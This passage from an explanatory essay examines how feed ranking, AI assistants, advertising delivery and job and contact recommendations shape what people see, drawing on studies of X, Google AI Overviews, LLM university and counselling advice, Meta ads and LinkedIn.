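| Post B | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With the higher weight, post A scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50 and comes first. With the lower weight, post B comes first, although the user's tastes and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a reply weight of about 5.6. A user who reads 50 of 1,700 candidate posts sees about 3 per cent of them, so a modest change in rank can decide whether she sees a post.

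The system then learns only from her responses to posts it showed her. Suppose she would respond to one in ten posts about gardening and one in ten about politics, and the system tries ten of each. There is a 35 per cent chance that she responds to none of the gardening posts. A system that always favoured the topic with the better record would then stop showing her gardening, and so never collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. Similarly, a college that wrongly sends a student to a remedial course never sees how the student would have done in the regular one. Engineers can limit the problem in recommender systems by deliberately showing some posts for which her response is hard to predict.

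The user's own choices create a second feedback loop. If she follows an account because the feed showed it to her, its posts become candidates for her feed from then on.

### What X has published about its ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to state their main ranking parameters in plain language. Most respond by publishing documentation. X has also voluntarily released code several times since 2023.

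In the 2023 version, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. A commentary from that time, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, describes two features of the formula as good. The formula apparently ignored how long a user paused over a post, so a post that people stared at but would never share did not score higher because of the staring. It also gave a high weight to negative feedback such as clicking "not interested", so users could improve their feeds with a little effort.

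X's newer system predicts users' responses with a model based on Grok, the company's own language model. X says in the notes to its code that the final score is still a weighted combination of those predictions. In August 2026, the company published its ranking code and its system for filtering problematic content, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. According to Li and Gao, the weight for a reply was 5.0 in the weights published that month, down from 13.5.

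Outsiders still cannot use X's published code to work out why a particular person saw a particular post. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision in the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running code depends on something X had not released. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but the live system may use another number. It also uses Grok to annotate each post, and Grok's instructions and weights are secret. The parts that decide what to filter and how to rank were among the hardest to inspect. X has since released newer code and some of its weights, so the number of gaps may have changed.

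The published weights may also matter less than the invented example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system as a simulation, using posts from the 2024 American election campaign. Changing the weights as X did in 2026 barely affected the order of posts (rank correlation 0.995). The gap in exposure between posts linking to trustworthy and untrustworthy sites did not change significantly. One likely reason is that posts that attract many replies tend to attract many likes too, whereas the two invented posts were strong in different ways.

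Changing the formula had more effect. Li and Gao found that, among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to untrustworthy sites got more of their engagement from reposts and less from replies. They therefore tested a rule that marks a post down unless the system predicts enough replies and quotations. The untrustworthy sites' share of exposure fell by 3 to 8 per cent, depending on how strict the rule was, and the simulated feed lost no engagement. But posts that raters had judged misleading moved down slightly less than other posts, because the engagement predictions contain little information about truth.

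### Engagement and what users say they want

Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought because it takes more effort than a like, but people also put effort into arguing. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their values, using a standard psychological scale of 19 values that range from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each person's feeds on the same scale. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values. Users engaged more with content they disagreed with, and the algorithm counted their angry engagement as interest. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Democrats were shown more of these posts, for reasons that are unclear.

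If replies partly reflect anger, a rule that requires more replies could promote quarrels as well as thoughtful posts. Li and Gao's simulation can't show whether this happens, because it measures the credibility of sources and not the mood of the replies.

Feeds could instead be ranked by what people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted to see more of, and a language model labelled posts so that software could rank them by those values. The new order had no correlation with the order in X's feed. This is weaker evidence against X's feed than it seems, because a ranking based on a few values ignores a post's topic, age and author, and so would differ from almost any other ranking.

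What people say they want is also a limited guide to what a feed should show them. A person may sincerely want more reporting on pension reform and then scroll past it every time. Still, the young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished the posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed should put first. They also weighed trustworthiness against relevance and judged the balance of a whole feed, which nobody can do by liking single posts. Bernstein does not recommend giving people only what they agree with.

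### What changes when the ranking changes

Changing a feed's ranking changes what people see. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. In the summer of 2023, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred American users.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
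|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The largest change was that users of the algorithmic feed saw fewer than half as many posts from news organisations, a difference that has little to do with whether content leans left or right.

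Effects on belief are much harder to find. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no detectable change in attitudes.

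The experiments tested what happened when people who had used a feed algorithm for years stopped using it in the last months of an election campaign, when many voters had made up their minds. That is too narrow a test to show that feed algorithms don't affect politics, as many readers concluded.

In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when the extension moved the posts down, and cooled by about as much when it moved them up. This is a small change, and ten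 days is too short to show whether it would last or grow. The researchers did not need X's permission, which matters because platforms have mostly decided who may run such experiments.

Gauthier and colleagues also worked without X's cooperation, and they could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

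People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on current issues than those who stayed. On an index of all the questions about policy and political news, the shift was 0.12 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching did not change which party people identified with or how hostile they were towards the other side.

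People who switched the algorithm off showed no change in their views, as in Meta's studies. This part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result.

The two halves may have had different results because they included different people. Those who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such traits, but they can't rule out differences they did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The effects also seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents. They were measured on one platform in one summer, about nine months after Elon Musk bought it, so they are weak evidence about feeds whose owners have other priorities.

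### How much users choose for themselves

A common defence of recommender systems is that they mostly reflect their users. People follow accounts they like and click on what interests them, so a one-sided feed may only reflect its owner's tastes. Good evidence supports this defence. Ronald Robertson and colleagues reported in 2023 that the news people visited was more partisan than the news Google Search had shown them.

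Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. They gave each bot a real person's viewing history, then had some bots keep copying that person's choices while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the difference was greatest for people with the most partisan histories. This suggests that the algorithm steered heavy partisans towards more moderate videos.

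Other experiments suggest that people's own choices explain only part of what they see. Ro'ee Levy randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Facebook was less likely to show people posts from the outlets they subscribed to when those outlets were on the opposing side. Levy also found that people who saw more news from the other side became less hostile to that side, but found no evidence that their political opinions changed.

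On X, the algorithm changed whom people chose to follow. After the seven weeks, about 12 per cent of the people who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who had not. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the gap amounts to about ten people, which would be weak evidence on its own. But Gauthier and colleagues also compared the chronological feeds that both groups would now see, and the feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who returned to the chronological feed would keep seeing those posts because she now followed the accounts. This may explain why switching an algorithm off has so little effect, and it makes users' choices harder to separate from the algorithm's influence than the defence assumes.

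Sen's point about lowered expectations applies here too. A user's list of followed accounts records her choices, but she chose from what a feed had shown her. The list therefore can't show how much freedom she had, although her choices are still genuine, since everyone discovers writers and friends through some channel.

A feed is only a weak bottleneck for most people, since anyone on X can switch to the other tab or go directly to a newspaper's website. Losing half the posts from news organisations matters more to the quarter of adults who rely mainly on social media than to people who also read a newspaper. But most users never change the default settings, though the law in some places now entitles them to a feed without profiling.

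### One answer in place of a list

An AI assistant that searches the web selects information in stages, much as a feed does. It turns the question into search queries, collects pages, picks the passages that seem relevant and writes an answer with a few links. Sometimes it skips the search and answers from patterns in its training data, with no sources.

A feed or a page of search results is a list, so the reader can see that there are more results and whether the first two disagree. An AI assistant's written answer merges its sources, and she can't see the pages it read and left out or the ones it never found. She can usually get other views by asking, which makes the assistant a less strict bottleneck than it first appears, but she won't think to ask unless she suspects that something is missing.

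Links to outside websites matter because they let people look beyond an AI answer, and fewer people now use them. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran a field experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In searches with a summary, clicks to outside websites fell by 39.8 per cent, according to *AI Overviews kosten laut Feldversuch 40 Prozent der Klicks* (Seyfferth, 2026).

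Two findings count against the view that fewer clicks are no loss because the summary has already told people what they needed. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece critical of Google, reports that Agarwal and Sen found no measurable improvement in how good people thought the search was or how easily they found information. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment in which people stayed on sites as long, and returned to the search page as often, with a summary as without one. If summaries only removed idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer and more purposeful. Some people may still have saved time in ways that these measures miss.

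Google's own figures seem more favorable. In December 2026 the company began showing website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. It said that half of the sites that appear in those features daily get a higher click rate there than in Google Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026) did not see this on most of the sites he checked (*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*). *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports a check of ten sites, which found that the combined click rate from the AI features was less than half the rate from ordinary search. Neither sample is representative.

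Google's claim could be true even if the total number of clicks is falling. Suppose 100 searches each show ten links and together produce 60 clicks. The links have appeared 1,000 times, so the click rate is 6 per cent. Now suppose the same searches each show a summary with four links and together produce 36 clicks. The click rate rises to 9 per cent because fewer links share the clicks, but the number of clicks falls by 40 per cent. The new rate doesn't include the six sites that lost their place. Wilson-Beales notes that the reports can't show how much traffic the AI features have displaced.

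Readers who don't click through to the sources depend on the assistant's answer being right. In the largest test of news answers, published in October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was seriously faulty in 31 per cent, with problems such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 per cent had major factual errors. The companies have since replaced the models, so the rates are probably lower now. Broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, which could have biased the grading, but this hardly explains a wrong attribution. Faulty sourcing is especially harmful because it makes other errors harder to find.

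Answers can also be accurate and still lean towards one body of knowledge. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to continue stories about a named South African, using twelve names, including their own. A character called Nompilo Tshuma woke up in a poor area, with a family making sacrifices for her. One called Schalk, an Afrikaner name, already had a bursary and an engineering society to join. The researchers also asked how African countries can achieve development, and judged that the answers did not consider explanations from the Global South.

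The study has only 112 answers, which its two authors interpreted themselves, and they call their findings suggestive. With so few answers for each name, some differences between the stories could be due to chance. But the pattern fits the tests of AI tutors, in which a name alone sometimes changed the teaching. McKenna and Tshuma add that the models can write about African thinkers when asked, which helps readers who already know whom to ask about.

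## Who is shown which courses, universities and jobs?

Courses and job vacancies have closing dates, so a person who hears of one too late can't apply. A student who never hears of a university has no real chance of studying there, even if it accepts applications from anyone and offers scholarships to students like her. In the terms of the capability approach, she lacks a conversion factor, the knowledge that the opportunity exists. Teachers, relatives and newspapers have always supplied that knowledge unevenly, and software now supplies a growing share of it.

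She is also unlikely to notice what she has missed. An employer who turns her down usually tells her, and she can ask why, but nobody tells her about the advertisements she wasn't shown. Her screen contains only what the system chose for her, so to see a pattern she would have to compare it with the screens of hundreds of other people. Researchers do something similar in an audit by presenting a system with people who differ in one respect, such as gender, and comparing what each of them gets.

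Nobody has time to read every vacancy, so some have to be left out. A job board that hides night shifts from someone who can't work nights helps her. Leaving out vacancies becomes a problem when the choice depends on something unrelated to what she wants or can do.

### How many applicants ask AI for advice

Estimates of how many applicants use AI to choose a university vary, partly because the surveys used different questions and sampled different groups. EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) found that 46 per cent of American high-school students did so in autumn 2025, up from 26 per cent that spring. In Britain, *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), by the university admissions service UCAS, found that 48 per cent of applicants who use AI at all did so, or about 42 per cent of all respondents. ICEF Monitor (2026), which covers international student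 recruitment, reports 17 per cent among 1,600 newly enrolled international students.

The highest figure comes from China, where a commercial research firm says that 78.4 per cent of this year's university candidates used AI to search for universities or draw up an application plan (Zhang, 2026, *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*). Candidates used to get this help from teachers, relatives and consultants. The education ministry and several internet companies now offer free tools, which could widen the options of families who can't pay a consultant.

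Most applicants still have other ways to learn about universities. Richards, in *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education*, reports that 13 per cent of British applicants who use AI when applying start with a chatbot, while 43 per cent start with university websites. Only 8 per cent would drop a university because an AI tool was negative about it, compared with 48 per cent after a bad open day. In EAB's American survey, about a third said they had discovered a college through AI, and 18 per cent said they had dropped one because of what it showed them. EAB sells colleges help with staying visible to AI tools, so it benefits if AI's influence looks large.

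These answers may understate the effect of early advice, because even a student who trusts open days more than chatbots may have used a chatbot to help choose which universities to visit.

### Where small models send students

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested which universities language models recommend to different students. The researchers invented 360 final-year undergraduates, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three financial backgrounds. Each student asked for three universities with a suitable master's programme and a good chance of acceptance. The researchers put every request ten times to each of three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and analysed more than 25,000 recommendations.

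Depending on the model, 52 to 80 per cent of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. These countries have 19 per cent of the 1,503 universities in the QS ranking, which the researchers used as their catalogue. They also have more than their share of the famous ones, so 19 per cent is too strict a benchmark. Even so, the request did not mention going abroad, and only about 3 per cent of the world's students study abroad, although the share is higher for master's degrees.

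The models also recommended a small range of universities. In response to the basic request, Gemma recommended 96 different universities, Mistral 229 and Llama 481. Of the 46 Indian universities in the ranking, Llama named one and the other two models named none.

The models suggested more prestigious universities to students who described a wealthier background. The researchers turned a university's rank R into a score of (1200 − R)/1199, so the top university scores 1 and any university ranked 1,200th or lower scores 0. Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for students who described their background as high-class and 0.57 for those who described it as low-class, which correspond to ranks of about 44 and 513. Llama's scores were closer together, at 0.90 and 0.79. A cheaper university may be good advice for a poorer student, but prestige is a poor guide to cost because some highly ranked universities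 charge little and others give large scholarships.

The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences and development studies, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. The pattern remained when the profile included an engineering degree with distinction, and women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy.

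To measure whether a student could realistically reach a university, Shailya and colleagues used a distance-decay formula:

A = e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country, and λ sets how quickly accessibility falls with distance. λ is set at 0.0001 for rich students, 0.0005 for those in the middle and 0.001 for poor students. London is about 6,700 km from New Delhi, so a British university's accessibility score is 0.51 for a rich Indian student, 0.04 for one in the middle and 0.001 for a poor one.

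This measure is crude. Any university in the student's own country scores the maximum of 1, however far away or expensive it is, and the formula leaves out visas, fees and scholarships. The researchers chose the values of λ by judgment and acknowledge that they may not match real barriers. The published averages also don't fit the formula. No two places are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a rich student's score can't fall below 0.135, but the paper reports Gemma's average for rich students as 0.125. Perhaps the researchers gave a zero to universities they couldn't identify. The accessibility scores therefore deserve little weight, but the counts of countries and universities don't depend on them.

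A student who suspects this bias can't easily correct it by changing her request. When the researchers asked for regionally accessible universities, Llama's prestige score fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while its accessibility score rose only from 0.31 to 0.40. Nigeria and Ghana became more visible, but South Africa and the Philippines disappeared from the scores for all three models.

The three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, and the study involved no real students. Its findings are a warning about cheap chatbots built on small models, but they are weak evidence about the assistants most applicants now use.

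### What larger models change

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2, in the role of an American school counsellor. The case descriptions were identical except for a label such as "low-income", and the models chose one of four answers, scored from 1 to 4. When the label was the only information about the student, the models rated the prospects of low-income students after graduation 0.59 points lower on average than those of students without a label, and those of affluent students 0.39 points higher.

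Across the income and class labels, the average gap from an unlabelled student was 0.31 points when the description gave only the label, and 0.08 when it included ordinary grades and attendance. For GPT-5.2, the gap was statistically significant for only one of 14 groups, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor. DeepSeek Reasoner showed a large bias even when the description included grades.

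These models had to answer with a single letter, whereas a real adviser can ask questions first. The result is still relevant to how applicants use AI. One girl told UCAS that she had asked an AI assistant, "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" If the assistant knew her neighbourhood and her worries about money but not her marks, her situation was close to the condition in which Adamczyk and colleagues found the most bias.

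Differences by gender persist in more recent models. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested four leading models on advice about negotiating a job offer. The models suggested lower salary targets to women than to otherwise equivalent men. They also put more weight on flexibility, caregiving and well-being when advising women, and on pay, mobility and advancement when advising men. A woman who asks one of these models how to negotiate may never learn that it would have suggested a higher salary to an equivalent man.

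On some tasks the bias is in the opposite direction. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and one from the Global South. They tested 2,560 pairs of countries and reversed the order of the names to cancel out the models' preference for whoever came first. They also estimated what each model would do if the two countries were equally rich.

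| Model | Chose the requester from the Global South | Estimate for equally rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favoured the requester from the poorer country, while the two small ones favoured the Global North regardless of the countries' incomes. AlDahoul and colleagues can't tell whether size, safety training or training data explains this difference. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models that directed most students to Western universities, so the two studies' findings on this model are consistent.

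Favouring the poorer country is a defensible way to break a tie, but a country's income is a rough proxy for a person's need. This rule would put a minister's son from Ethiopia ahead of a cleaner's daughter from Portugal. The preferences also appeared only because the researchers forced a choice; in a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) reports a similar preference in models that judged college applicants. The models tended to support poorer applicants, though by how much varied between models, and to mark down strong applicants who had faced no hardship.

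### Who sees an advertisement

On Facebook or Instagram, an advertiser chooses a target audience, and Meta's software then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond, much as a feed ranks posts. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether this step sorts people by race. They ran pairs of advertisements for online degrees, one for a for-profit college and one for a public university, with the same audience, budget and timing. Black students make up 25 per cent of students at American for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones. Studies have found that for-profit students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere.

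Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers worked it out from location. Using North Carolina's voter records, which include race, they built an audience of Black voters from one group of areas and White voters from another, so that each viewer's area revealed their race. They then swapped the areas and repeated the test to make sure location did not explain the result.

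The researchers compared the Black share of people who saw the for-profit college's advertisement with the Black share of those who saw the public university's. If Meta's software treated the two advertisements alike, the difference would be about zero. With neutral pictures, the Black share was higher for the for-profit college in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In one test the difference was 7 percentage points, and it rose to 11 when the researchers used the colleges' own style of advertisement, with students' faces. At least 1,500 people saw each advertisement, so a 7-point difference is nearly four standard errors.

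The advertisers had chosen a balanced audience, so the skew came from Meta's software. Imana and colleagues suspect that the software learned from past behaviour, including years in which for-profit colleges aimed their recruitment at Black students. If so, this is the same feedback loop as in a feed, except that other people's responses also affect what someone sees.

A gap of this size excludes nobody, since both groups saw both advertisements and anyone can look up a public university. The audit also didn't track who enrolled. The gap matters most for people who first learn about college from advertising, and colleges advertise all year. A civil rights group has sued Meta over the practice in Washington, D.C., and in July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* by the Washington Lawyers'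 Committee, which represents the plaintiff. The ruling does not decide whether Meta discriminated.

The evidence on job advertisements is older and shows larger differences between groups. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90 per cent men and the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent women. In 2021 Imana and colleagues compared advertisements for jobs that needed the same qualifications, such as delivery driving for two companies, one with mostly male drivers and the other with mostly female drivers. They found a skew by gender on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, which suggests that platforms can avoid it.

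A system can show an advertisement to more men than women without having learned a stereotype. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology, because advertisers compete harder for young women's attention, which makes them more expensive to reach. A system that only tried to get the most views for its budget would show the advertisement mostly to men.

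After a legal settlement with the US government, Meta introduced a system in 2023 that adjusts bids so that the mix of people who see a housing advertisement stays close to the mix who see advertisements generally. It later extended the system to job and credit advertisements but not to education, so the system did not cover the college advertisements that Imana and colleagues tested.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook had mainly shown "typically female professions" to women, Dotto reported for CNN. In October the French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion after finding that almost only men saw advertisements for mechanics' jobs, according to The European's *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*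 (2025).

### Job recommendations that narrow or widen a search

Job boards also recommend vacancies directly. Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn audited four Chinese job boards in 2024 with invented applicants who differed only in gender. The boards recommended lower-paid jobs at smaller firms to the women than to the men, in advertisements with more gendered wording. According to a summary by Shailya and colleagues, this was mainly because the boards matched vacancies to the gender on the profile.

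The same kind of software can show people jobs they would not have looked for. Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller invited about 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for work once a week for 12 weeks on a website the researchers had designed. For half of them, the site used labour-market data to suggest other occupations that might suit them, and listed vacancies in each. These people considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews. The gain was mainly among those who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. The trial was too small to show whether the suggestions also led to more people finding jobs.

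Thomas Le Barbanchon, Lena Hensvik and Roland Rathelot tested recommendations on a much larger scale, on Sweden's biggest online job board. Their system learned from users' clicks and produced 59 million personal recommendations. Employment over the following six months was 0.6 per cent higher among people who received them. The gain was small, but recommendations cost little to produce. The gain was larger for unemployed and less-educated people, and suggestions outside a person's usual occupation seemed to help more.

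An experiment in Denmark found a limit to such gains. Steffen Altmann and colleagues gave unemployed people an online dashboard with vacancies and suggested occupations, and varied the share who got it across regions. Where fewer than half of job seekers had the dashboard, its users worked and earned about 9 per cent more in the following year. Where more people had it, the gain shrank because users were competing for the same vacancies. The Swedish researchers found little such competition, perhaps because their recommendations were more personal.

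### When everyone relies on the same model

The Danish result is a mild form of algorithmic monoculture. The problem is more serious when many employers use the same software to reject people. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If the ten programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them reject this person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same program, the chance is one in five.

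In the middle row of the table, all ten programs share a fault that rejects one applicant in ten, and their other errors are independent.

| Errors of the ten programs | Rejected by all ten | Accepted by all ten | Average rejections per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | fewer than 1 | 1,074 | 2 |
| Half shared | 1,000 | 2,772 | 2 |
| Identical | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2 |

The average person gets two rejections in every case, so no single employer would notice a difference, but sharing concentrates the rejections on the same people. Hedden and Raghavan's objection still applies where the number of jobs is fixed, because someone else then gets the job. Even if just as many people are out of work, though, it matters to those rejected everywhere that they can't get past the fault by applying again.

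Real language models probably belong somewhere near the middle row. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them and found that, when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Employers who each choose the best model available may therefore end up with similar mistakes even if they use different suppliers.

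Students who ask AI for advice are also affected when different systems make the same mistakes. Suppose a teacher, a cousin and a website would each fail to mention a suitable course half the time, for unrelated reasons. A student who asks all three would miss it one time in eight. If she instead asks three chatbots that tend to leave out the same courses, she would miss it about half the time, and she may think she has checked thoroughly because they agree.

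## How do social media and AI companions shape which relationships people can have?

Ratti and Graves use social media as their example of a bottleneck on affiliation, one of Nussbaum's capabilities. People often hear about a job from someone they know, whom they may have met through a website. Friendship differs from a job or a university place because nobody allocates it, and because what a tool does to one friend also affects the other. With chatbots that act as friends or partners, someone may also spend her time on a relationship that involves no other person.

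### Whom a platform suggests

LinkedIn, a social network for professional contacts, shows its members a list of "People You May Know". The software predicts how likely a member is to invite a particular person, how likely that person is to accept, and how much the two would then interact. LinkedIn sets how much each prediction counts, as X does in its ranking formula. One of the most important inputs is the number of contacts two people already share.

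Ranking suggestions by the chance of a new link favours friends of friends. Suppose a member would invite a colleague's colleague 10 per cent of the time, and that person would accept 80 per cent of the time. The chance of a new link is 8 per cent. If she would invite a useful stranger in another industry 2 per cent of the time, and he would accept 30 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.6 per cent. The colleague's colleague scores about 13 times as high. Once they are linked, she shares more contacts with everyone else in that circle, so their scores rise too.

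The software has fewer shared contacts to use when someone has just moved to another country or is the first in her family to enter a profession. Existing contacts are a social conversion factor, so people with many of them get more from the same list.

In 2022 Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues reported in *Science* how LinkedIn's suggestions of people to connect with affect careers. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had argued in the 1970s that acquaintances, or "weak ties", help more than close friends in finding a job, because close friends mostly know the same things. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave more than 20 million members different versions of its suggestion algorithm, some of which produced more weak ties and others more strong ones. These members made about two billion new connections, and the researchers traced 600,000 new jobs.

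They measured the strength of a tie between two members, i and j, as

strength = M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

where M is the number of contacts they share and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the numbers of contacts each of them has. The formula gives the shared contacts as a fraction of everyone the two know between them, and the 2 removes the pair themselves. Two people with 200 contacts each and 10 in common have a strength of 10/388, or about 0.03. With 60 in common it is 60/338, or about 0.18.

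The researchers counted a job as passed along a tie when a member joined a company where the other had been working at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. In the randomised data, weaker ties helped more, although a simple comparison had suggested the opposite. The chance that a new tie led to a job rose with the number of contacts the pair shared, up to about ten, and then fell. When the researchers measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that rely heavily on software, but to fewer in less digital industries.

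A suggestion list that relies too heavily on shared contacts therefore probably keeps some members from changing jobs. The measure of jobs gained through contacts is indirect, since the contact may have had nothing to do with the hiring, and LinkedIn has employed two of the five researchers. But random assignment at this scale is strong evidence that the design of a contact list affects careers. It provides little evidence about friendship, because a contact who mentions a vacancy may be no help to someone who is ill or grieving.

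### Friends' posts and strangers' videos

Once two people are connected, the feed affects how much they hear from each other. The best figures on this come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta held a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that people now use Facebook and Instagram mainly to watch videos, as they use TikTok and YouTube, and the judge agreed.

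| American users, January 2025 | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | under 15% | 5% |
| Change in friends' share of time over two years | down almost a quarter | down more than a third |
| Change in the share of time spent on Reels | more than doubled | more than tripled |

Reels are short videos, almost all by strangers, that an algorithm picks for each user. Someone who spends an hour a day on each app sees about ten minutes of friends' content on Facebook and four on Instagram. Meta supplied these figures, and a low share for friends helped its case, but the FTC could challenge them during a trial that lasted more than six weeks. The case continues, and Meta repeated the feed figures to an appeals court in August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the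 FTC’s monopoly case fails* (2026).

The FTC and Meta disagreed about why people saw less from friends in their feeds. The FTC said that users kept asking for more posts from friends and that Meta, facing little competition, ignored them. The judge found that friends post less. People now share news in private messages and group chats, and long-standing users' friend lists are full of people they have lost touch with. An internal Instagram presentation said that the company was running out of friends' posts to show.

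Two of Meta's experiments supported the judge's view. Facebook showed some users 20 per cent more content from friends and others 20 per cent less, and time spent on Facebook barely changed in either group. Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, and users who had Reels spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app than that group did.

These experiments are good evidence about what holds people's attention, but weaker evidence about friendship. In the first, Facebook changed what each user saw without changing how much her friends posted. If everyone's posts reached more friends, people might get more replies and post more, but an experiment on scattered users cannot detect that. Time spent is also a poor measure of keeping in touch. A user might spend the same half-hour on either version of the feed and learn of a cousin's illness on only one.

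The move to private messages shows that the feed is not a strict bottleneck between close friends, because they have other ways to talk. People mainly lose contact with acquaintances they wouldn't add to a group chat, such as a former classmate or a colleague from two jobs ago. The LinkedIn experiments suggest that these acquaintances can be quite valuable, although the ruling describes what users have lost as "marginal posts from marginal friends".

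### Leaving alone and leaving together

An app has *network effects* when its value to each user depends on how many others use it. If a student society announces its meetings only on Instagram, a student without an account misses them. In Fishkin's terms, this makes the app a stricter bottleneck, although no designer chose to shut her out. Changing the ranking formula would not make it less strict, because the other members would still be on Instagram.

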